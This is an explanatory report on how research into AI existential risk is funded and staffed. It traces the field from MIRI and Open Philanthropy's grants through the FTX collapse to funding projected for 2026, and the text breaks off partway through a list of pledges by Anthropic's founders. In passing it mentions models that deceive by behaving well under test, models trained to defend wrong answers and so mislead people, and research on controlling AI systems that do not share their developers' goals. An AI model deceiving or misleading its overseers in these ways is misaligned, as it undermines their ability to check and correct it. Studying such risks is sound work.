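# Funding and career obstacles for researchers working on AI existential risk

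## Who are these researchers, and what do they need money and recognition for?

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers discuss several ways this could happen, including humans losing control of their future to AI systems more capable than themselves, or a small group using such systems to gain and hold unprecedented power over everyone else. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February 2026 article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, treats both as existential. AI scientists disagree sharply about the danger. More than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a one-sentence warning that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, a scientist of the same standing as Hinton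 and Bengio, has called worries about extinction "preposterous".

A small field of researchers tries to understand and reduce existential risk from AI. They need salaries, computing power and AI models to experiment on. They also need recognition, because companies will share unreleased models, and legislators will make time to meet, only with people who seem competent. Much of their funding also depends on whether they seem competent.

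### What they work on

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A good example is debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. It is meant for cases where a supervisor knows less than the system and so cannot check its answers. A second system, usually a copy of the first, attacks an answer, the first system defends it, and the supervisor decides which side won. The idea is that she may be able to judge the exchange even where she could not have judged the answer (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025).

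Other researchers test language models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations, partly because a deceptive model could behave well in any test of its outputs. One interpretability project alters a model's internal activity while it runs to make its responses less harmful. Forecasters try to estimate when AI might become dangerous and how likely a disaster is. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 5% or more. Governance researchers design rules and institutions, such as licensing requirements based on how much computing went into training a model.

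Suppose someone two years out of a doctorate wants to know whether debate still works when one of the debaters is trying to mislead. She plans to use "sandwiching", a test design Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021. It requires a subject the model knows better than a layperson but less well than an expert, so she picks medicine. She trains one copy of a model to defend wrong answers to medical questions, has another copy attack them, and asks lay judges for a verdict. Physicians then mark the verdicts. If the judges do much better after a debate than after seeing only the answer, debate has passed this test. For this she needs a year's salary, fees for the judges and physicians, a lot of computing power, and a model whose owner lets her retrain it.

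### Where they work, and on what money

Where a researcher works largely determines which of these needs are met. AI companies offer the best pay, the most computing power and the newest models, including some that outsiders have never used, but their staff give up some freedom to speak. The blogger thezvi, who wants AI development slowed, writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (autumn 2026) that current employees face cultural pressure not to talk publicly about existential risk, and sometimes lack permission to do so. This is one commentator's account, and the companies do publish safety research, including reports on misbehaviour by their own models. Jobs at these companies can also end abruptly. According to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the same week that David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety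 reports, resigned in protest.

Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate models, can choose their own questions and publish more freely. Most rely on donations, have to buy their computing, and can see unreleased models only when a company agrees. A university gives a professor a stable salary, doctoral students, and the most freedom to publish, but it rarely has the necessary computers. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) argued that academics needed public money for computing before they could study the largest models.

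Government institutes pay on public-sector scales and can use the state's standing to negotiate access to models, though officials may hold back sensitive findings. They have become large employers. The UK AI Security Institute has about 50 technical staff, the most of any organization in the list behind *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the discussion forum of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers). An independent researcher has no employer and lives on personal grants. She can publish anything, but she can use only the models and computers that are open to the public or that she can pay for.

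If the applicant with the debate proposal has no employer to pay for it, she will meet several kinds of money:

- A grant is money that she does not repay, from a grantmaker, meaning a person or body that decides which projects receive donated or public funds. She can usually write the application around her own question.
- A request for proposals is a public call on topics that the funder has chosen in advance. If the call covers methods of supervising AI she is in luck; if it covers cybersecurity she has to bend the project or wait.
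- A regrant comes from an individual to whom a funder has given a budget to spend on his or her own judgement. One well-informed person may say yes within days, provided she can reach that person.
- Donated computing credits let her run models or use a company's machines up to a set value. They do nothing for her rent.
- An equity investment buys shares in a company. She would have to found one and find something to sell, perhaps software that checks other firms' models, and the experiment would then compete with the product for her time.

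### Why funders find the work speculative

The debate proposal is speculative in three ways: the harm it addresses has not occurred, feedback on whether it helps will be slow, and nobody agrees on what success would look like. Plenty of respectable science has one of these features. Pure mathematics, for example, can go decades without a use, but mathematicians agree on what a proof is. Research with all three is less common, and each feature worries funders for a different reason.

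No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, and nobody will ever have a record of past human extinctions to learn from. A foundation that buys malaria nets can estimate deaths averted per dollar, but the equivalent figure for AI existential risk research rests on opinions, which differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, while superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. A funder who trusts the superforecasters should value the same project at roughly an eighth of what the experts' figure implies. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also quote Jason Matheny's argument that extinction risks are market failures because whoever pays to reduce one gets no perceptible benefit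 from doing so. An investor has no obvious customer to charge, and a national science agency would be paying for something that mostly benefits people abroad.

Slow feedback is a separate problem. The applicant will know within a year how her lay judges did, but not whether debate works on a system far more capable than any she could test, which is the result that matters for existential risk. Critch and Krueger warned that a technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could do harm by creating a false sense of security. A funder that renews grants every year or two based on results is therefore judging a proxy for what it wants, and cannot quickly learn how good the proxy is.

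Even a patient funder would have no agreed test of whether the research had worked. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that as systems become harder to supervise, it also becomes harder to tell whether supervision has removed the unwanted behaviour. Sandwiching avoids this problem by having physicians mark the verdicts, but the field is worried about cases where no human expert could mark them. Competent reviewers might not even agree that a success was good news, since training models to defend wrong answers, for example, might make them better at misleading people. Critch and Krueger describe 29 research directions that might reduce existential risk, list possible harmful side effects of each, and say that none is guaranteed to help.

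Reviewers who cannot check a result tend to rely on the applicant's publications and reputation, but these are also weak signals in this field. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that existential risk from AI had first reached the public as science fiction, which put some academics off, and that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed it at length. Much of the discussion since then has taken place on web forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which a university reviewer may never have read.

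### How many there are, and who counts

The latest full count, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers make one) in September 2025, with roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The same author had estimated 400 in 2022. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number at a few dozen full-time people in 2017.

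The author admits that his method was rough. He searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites, and guessed what share of the staff worked on AI safety. This limited the count to organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. One commenter, a safety researcher in academia, objected that many people do such work in places without the label, that Chinese institutes were missing, and that the undercount probably outweighs any overcount. There is some overcount. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is listed with 25 people, but one of its members thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI. The technical table also lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other.

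80,000 Hours agrees with the commenter and estimates that "a few thousand" people work on the most important risks, still no more than the staff of one large conservation charity. It also describes the 1,100 as people working on existential risk, which is more than the count can support. The count's author says the technical staff mostly do empirical work on subjects such as alignment, robustness, and attempts to trick models into ignoring their rules. That work bears on misuse and everyday failures as well as on extinction. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* gives a narrower figure from January 2023. It estimates that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000, and that perhaps 800 more held complementary roles.

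Counts of safety staff differ even for a single company. The forum post puts Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40. Half a year later, the columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for safety staff. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the firm found 119 at Anthropic, and 373 among the more than 11,000 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. Those counts included temporary fellows and people who work on users' mental health. Anthropic replied that 119 "materially understates" the true number, but none of the companies supplied a more accurate figure.

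Much of this spread comes from a dispute over what AI safety is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three conceptions. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field is exclusively or mainly about catastrophes from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, the field is a branch of safety engineering, and a project belongs if it uses methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis. A study of racial bias in a hiring system counts as AI safety under the Safety Conception but not under the Catastrophic Conception. A philosophical paper on whether intelligent agents would seek power counts under both of these, but not under the Engineering Conception.

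Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the Safety Conception because it explains why such different kinds of work form one field, and because they think it should reduce more harm. People who set priorities would judge each project on its merits, and policymakers would hear from researchers on bias and privacy as well as from those who study catastrophe. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reach a similar view after reviewing the literature. They searched two databases, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and selected 383 papers from more than 2,700. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, and only a few papers discussed existential risk directly. They conclude that a definition centred on extinction misdescribes the field and drives away potential allies, and that a broader one could bring in more funding.

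Their evidence is good for showing that the wider field exists, but weaker as a measure of how much work on existential risk there is. They searched for variants of "robust" alongside "safe" and "align", which was bound to bring in papers on noisy data. Their search also ended in November 2023 and, as they acknowledge, left out most preprints and all of the forums where much of the existential-risk discussion happens.

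There is a case for also keeping a narrower category, at least for counting researchers and funding. Critch and Krueger chose to focus on extinction because it is a relatively concrete outcome that nearly everyone agrees is bad. A donor who wants to know whether work on extinction is neglected learns little from a total that includes all other safety work. Semafor reported that researchers at Georgetown University, using a broad definition, found about 30,000 AI safety papers over five years, or about 2% of all AI research. The field looks modest but well established by that figure, and tiny by the 2023 estimate of 400 people. Funding totals also depend on the definition. A public programme to help image classifiers cope with blurry photographs counts as safety spending under the Safety Conception, but hardly counts under the Catastrophic Conception.

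Whether researchers count as working on existential risk can also depend on how they describe their work. Critch and Krueger observed that most work relevant to existential safety is also relevant to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems because they are more concrete. The applicant with the debate proposal could present it to a health funder as a check on bad medical advice from chatbots, or to a donor worried about extinction as preparation for systems that no one can supervise. She would run the same experiment either way, but a narrow count would probably include her only if she gave the second description.

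## How was this work paid for before it was a recognised field?

For its first fifteen years, research on AI existential risk had no public call for proposals. Researchers lived mostly on gifts from individuals who were convinced by their arguments. Larger funders arrived from 2015 onwards and had to choose projects in a subject with very few qualified reviewers.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer without a university degree, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to prepare humanity for machines more intelligent than people. For years its staff mostly explained the problem to others by writing for the public, courting intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. They moved to full-time technical research only in 2013, when they renamed the organisation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute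 (MIRI). This account comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker set up by the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

The institute ran on a small number of donations. Its budget for 2009 was $541,080, and it lost $118,803 to theft that year. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director by 2012, said it had produced so little research because a serious research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year and need mathematicians who already cared about the problem, and the institute had neither the money nor the mathematicians. So the staff built an audience first, with essays on rational thinking, the conference, and a Harry Potter novel that Yudkowsky published free online. An outside grantmaker could easily see these projects as a distraction, but they also brought the institute supporters. At least one person who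 came to it through the conference became a donor and joined the board.

GiveWell recommends charities based on evidence of what they achieve, and people kept asking it about the institute. GiveWell (2010) called the risks and upsides of AI "enormous" and thought it a shame that many people laughed the subject off, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Interview notes by Karnofsky (2011) give some idea of why. When asked to list everything the institute was doing, its staff mentioned a plan for a panel of eminent experts who would make sense of the research on topics such as diet and nutrition.

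### The critique of 2012

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute's central idea at the time was "Friendly" AI, a theory of how to give a vastly superhuman system goals that would be good for people. Karnofsky thought that even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the institute's argument that its design was safe, switching the machine on would carry a more than 90% chance of disaster. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

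Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. Google Maps is an example, because it scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the decision to the driver. An agent, by contrast, works out the best-scoring action and then carries it out. He argued that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and that a very capable tool might help people solve the safety problem itself. He found almost nothing from the institute on this possibility. His third objection was that the future would probably look so unlike the institute's scenario that its theory would be irrelevant, and he put the chance of that above 90% too.

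The rest of the critique was about the organisation. Supporters had pointed Karnofsky to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had not seen either publicly endorse the institute's specific views. He thought the staff considered themselves unusually rational but lacked the achievements to show for it, and that they passed up chances to test themselves. He suggested things that would change his mind, including commercially viable innovations and prestigious awards. He wanted outsiders to be able to check whether the people and their work were any good.

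Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's most prominent figures did too. He still found existential risk a promising cause, and advised that donors set on it could put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later charitable grants, and wait for better organisations to appear.

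Muehlhauser read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. He conceded less on the theory. He argued that powerful tools could also cause havoc in ways their designers had missed, and that because agents would be more useful than tools, somebody would build them however careful the first few teams were. Either way, he thought, humanity would need experts on the problem. He also thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to replace it, and warned that withholding funding would stop improvements already under way.

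Karnofsky's tests would screen out cranks, but also people who were right early and had not yet had time to collect prizes and endorsements. The reply that an organisation needs more money before it can prove itself is one that any weak charity could make. Donors had to judge the arguments for themselves, which is how an institute without academic standing had survived for twelve years.

### The review of 2016

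Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had to decide on a grant to MIRI. By then MIRI's annual expenses had grown to $1.65 million, slightly more than its income. This time Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent results instead of relying on general impressions. MIRI submitted three finished papers, an unpublished draft, and a result it presented in person. Four of the five dealt with assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computing to verify. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself.

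Two of the funder's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) reviewed each of the four papers. The funder also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a full day to compare impressions.

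Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for one paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that its outside reviewer rated highly. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers also doubted the research's relevance, and agreed strongly that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's language models, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

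MIRI had predicted this reception. Before the review, it told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the research had made substantial progress, unless they had far more discussion with its staff than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the poor ratings were weak evidence of the work's quality. Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to the reviews but treated its own verdict as uncertain, partly because Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest among the advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. He was also the adviser closest to MIRI, and Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff partly because older papers might include collaborations with him.

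Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant partly because the research might turn out better than it looked and was unlikely to attract money from traditional sources. Its other reasons did not depend on the five papers. MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give AI systems the right values since 2001, when very few others were paying attention, and it had inspired or helped other researchers. It also shared Open Philanthropy's commitment to effective altruism, and its senior staff had given a lot of time to the review. However, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid of being associated with it.

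MIRI (2016) described Open Philanthropy's grant as the largest it had ever received and its second-largest contribution overall. The grant followed a $300,000 donation from Blake Borgeson, and MIRI still assumed in its plans for growth that other donors would keep giving. In 2017 Open Philanthropy increased its support to $3.75 million over three years, and Good Ventures records a further $2,652,500 over two years. By then Open Philanthropy, which began as an offshoot of GiveWell, was giving MIRI more than $1 million a year, although GiveWell had twice declined to recommend MIRI.

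The review shows how much credentials mattered once a professional grantmaker was involved. MIRI received money without them, but only a third of the annual sum under consideration, and partly for things it had done before anyone was reviewing its papers. A newcomer with the same five results but no such history would have had a much weaker case.

### The Future of Life Institute's competition

Academics had meanwhile received their first invitation to apply for funding. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 to interest AI researchers in the problems that advanced AI might cause. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of both Skype and the institute, paid for it by himself. The 79 participants included prominent AI researchers, and more than 8,600 people eventually signed the open letter that came out of the conference.

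Elon Musk then gave $10 million. Kumar (2015) quotes his reason in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Yudkowsky's institute had made much the same argument for over a decade, but it did not have the professors' signatures.

The Future of Life Institute (2015) requested proposals in two rounds. It received about 300 applications seeking about $100 million, and invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July it announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. Musk provided $6 million of the funding. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff had read the applications and thought that good ones would otherwise go unfunded.

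Published totals for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 AI safety grants differ slightly. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to about $6.7 million. All three figures are around 7% of what applicants requested.

More than a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to a research centre on AI strategy under the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four awards paid for workshops, conferences and training. The other 32 funded research projects, and 25 of those went to people at universities. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a leading AI researcher, received the largest project grant, $342,727, to study how machines could learn and act on human values. Other recipients worked on systems that explain their decisions, software that detects when it is about to fail,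 autonomous weapons, and the economic effects of AI. Only a few project titles mentioned superintelligence. A good part of this money would not count as spending on existential risk under narrower definitions of the field.

Some of the awards went to people outside universities. MIRI received $250,000 for its research on superintelligence and another $49,310 for AI Impacts, Katja Grace's forecasting project, a year before Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's papers. Kaj Sotala, who applied through a small nonprofit, Theiss Research, received the smallest award, $20,000. Open Philanthropy thought the panel had judged proposals on their quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing safety field.

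Dario Amodei, who sat on the panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued for 11 proposals to go through to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. In its follow-up a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy thought these proposals would probably have failed at the first stage without him.

Applicants with established careers had less reason to accept the terms. Expert reviewers had told the organisers that smaller budgets were more likely to win, and the organisers passed this on to finalists, advising them to stay under $100,000. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads, and some applicants did not know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their institutions. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out between rounds despite strong proposals, and Open Philanthropy suspected this was partly because the process took so much effort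 for such modest sums. It also noticed that deep learning was under-represented among the winners, which was unfortunate given how important deep learning later became. Many three-year projects received about $60,000 a year, less than the funder would have expected one graduate student to cost.

The grantees reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and took part in or organised 87 workshops, but those numbers don't measure whether the funding had changed the direction of anyone's research. Open Philanthropy became more worried afterwards about researchers describing their usual work as AI safety and carrying on as before. It judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow, and another nine promising enough that it might have funded them itself. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism who would have been somewhat likely to do similar work anyway. The staff had not evaluated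 the projects in depth and had low confidence in these judgements.

The competition may have mattered more for the field's reputation. It showed academics that they could be paid to work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy thought it had made such research look more legitimate. Russell later persuaded the US National Science Foundation to put similar language into one of its calls for proposals. The foundation's programme director had approached him partly because of the open letter.

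### Open Philanthropy's large grants

Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and its contribution to the competition was an early step. Four of the five later grants listed here were much larger, and none of the five came from an open call.

| Date | Recipient | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | 5 years | $1.1 million |
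| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | 3 years | $10 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| January 2021 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $11,955,246 | 5 years | $2.4 million |

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which had worked on the problem for years, one year of funding after an unusually thorough review. The same month it gave Russell five years of funding to set up a new centre. Open Philanthropy argued that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about the subject. Russell's standing was part of what it was paying for, since doctoral students and other professors would follow him but not MIRI. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records the renewal at more than twice the original sum, to expand research and student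 training.

Open Philanthropy (2017) made a different kind of grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old that worked mostly on making AI more capable. It gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in general support. In return, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from this partnership than from the research the money would pay for.

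Hoffman wrote in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the amount was not meaningful to OpenAI, OpenAI must instead have been getting the endorsement of a respected safety funder. Defenders of the grant answer that OpenAI would have existed without the grant, and that a board member could press its leaders to spend time on safety. It is hard to establish how much Karnofsky changed there, because public records rarely show what a board would have done otherwise. He did have formal power, as one of the few directors remaining when OpenAI announced Musk's departure from the board in early 2018.

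The people involved knew each other well. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Christiano had also won $50,000 in the 2015 competition and reviewed MIRI's papers in 2016, and Amodei was a reviewer in both cases. The field was so small that a funder could hardly get informed advice from strangers. But an unknown applicant had to convince someone in a very small group, and a mistake by one trusted adviser could affect several grants at once.

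### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, who had become a billionaire through the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund with colleagues in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. Nick Beckstead, who had been the main investigator for Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI, led the fund.

The fund held an open call, made grants chosen by its own staff, and experimented with regranting through about a hundred regrantors. Staff checked the regrantors' recommendations for serious risks and conflicts of interest but did not repeat the whole assessment. A student or independent researcher with no publications could therefore get a salary because one regrantor knew her work and thought well of it. Someone who knew no regrantors could apply through the open call. Within months the fund had committed more than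 $100 million across all its causes.

FTX ran out of money in November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, which the company had misused. Beckstead and his team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Some grantees had already left jobs or hired staff because they expected money that never arrived.

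Grantees who had been paid did not know whether they could safely spend the money, and some had already spent it. Bankruptcy law in the United States allows the managers of a failed company to demand the return of some payments it made before the collapse, so that creditors can share the money. Charities can face these demands, called clawbacks, even if they took the money in good faith. The FTX estate did pursue recipients, and several organisations returned money or negotiated settlements.

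Regranting had spread funding decisions across a hundred people, but all the money came from one donor, so even regrantors who were excellent judges of research could not protect their grantees from losing their funding. Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost theirs. Researchers whom a regrantor had approved within days now had to make their case again, to a funder that many of them had previously been able to bypass.

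## How much money is there now, and who controls it?

Private funders look set to commit about $1.8 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly three and a half times as much as in 2025. More than half should come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A growing part of the money comes from shares in AI companies, and grantees who lived through the FTX collapse have reason to ask where a funder's money comes from.

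### The main funders

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building (work that brings people into a research field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

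Other funders publish less. Most of their figures below are rough estimates from announcements, websites and lists of grants.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own forecast |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $350M | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI | none | $250M | Guess from its plan to give $1B to all causes |
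| Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M | Its own plan, in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money | $35M | $30M | Middle of its planned range |
| Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026 | none | $20M | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Estimate |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes fast grants for several donors | $10M | unknown | None |
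| Manifund, an open platform for grants and regranting | $6M | $6M | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact, a training organisation | none | $4M | Its own plan |
| Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, often to individuals | $3M | unknown | None |

These sums add up to about $505 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026, so Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 70% to about 56%. The 2025 share is fairly reliable. Counting the grants on Coefficient Giving's website gives $400 million instead of $351 million, which would raise its share only to 72%. The fall in 2026 is much less certain, because it depends on Longview keeping up its pace and on the OpenAI Foundation spending a quarter of its budget on AI safety. If Longview moved no money after June and the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to safety, Coefficient Giving's share would rise to about 74%.

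Some of this money appears twice. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot, the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through Manifund, and Lightcone Commons gets part of its first budget from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Removing Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot altogether would reduce the 2026 total by less than 2%, but the overlap makes the field appear to have more independent sources of money than it does.

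Unpublished grants leave a bigger gap in the data. Coefficient Giving gave about $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 but did not publish every grant, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the unpublished money went to AI safety. Longview moves most of its money by advising private donors, who don't have to announce what they give. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources, so it has the same gap.

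The totals also include commitments that may cover several years, so researchers will not have spent $1.78 billion by the end of December. Funders differ on what counts as AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's programme includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and a narrow count of work on existential risk would exclude much of this.

### What a large grant looks like

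Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on whether it hires successfully and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. It confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

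Coefficient Giving now deliberately moves faster than it did when it reviewed MIRI in 2016. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking to him about an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Irving and Tsimerman both had strong reputations before they applied, so their cases are weak evidence of how fast an unknown applicant would get an answer.

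Established organisations are growing too. Redwood Research studies ways to control AI systems that may not share their developers' goals. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving later said its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. That is more than double what Epoch had received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years.

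FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in 2022, has several major funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters for the commitments FAR.AI obtained in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, and argues that having several funders makes it more independent and better able to survive the loss of one. That is plausible, but the announcement does not say how much each gave. If one provided most of the money, losing that funder could still force FAR.AI to lay off staff.

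Resolution says it wants to put rigorous alignment research on a more equal footing with the companies building the most advanced AI. The current gap is hard to measure. Tuna speaks of hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable, but there is no agreed line between that spending and spending on safety, and the companies also fund safety research of their own. A narrower comparison is with Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, expects to commit a little over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in all of 2026, which is about 6% of Anthropic's revenue for those six months.

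### Whose fortunes pay for it

Coefficient Giving could keep operating even if AI shares fell sharply. In November 2025, Forbes India estimated Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, at about $10 billion more. His stake in Anthropic, which dates from 2021, was by then worth an estimated $500 million, a little over 2% of those two sums combined.

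The stake is probably worth much more now. Investors paid $14.10 per share in September 2025, adjusted for a later share split, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 per share. If the $500 million estimate used the earlier price, and nobody has sold any of the stake, it would have been worth nearly $3 billion at the listing price.

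Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the funding round in which Moskovitz invested. Observer describes both men as being among the founders and investors who are speeding up AI development while using their philanthropy to shape its effects.

The OpenAI Foundation depends on one company for nearly everything it could give. AI Coachella Valley (2026), a regional business briefing, puts its stake at about 26% of OpenAI, or roughly $220 billion, which is consistent with the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2026. OpenAI was still unlisted when Anthropic went public, so private investors agreed this valuation, and the foundation could not simply sell its shares on an exchange. The foundation plans to give $1 billion across all causes in 2026, less than half a percent of the stake's value.

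### What Anthropic's listing released

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company raised more than $107 billion by selling shares to the public and to companies such as Google and Nvidia. Nearly all of that money went to Anthropic to run its business. KBBI reports that Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in total, worth about $280 million each at the listing price. The listing gave people who had promised shares to charity a public price for them and, eventually, a way to sell them, but it did not itself give anything to charity.

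There are three sets of promises:

- The founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report, notes that these pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.
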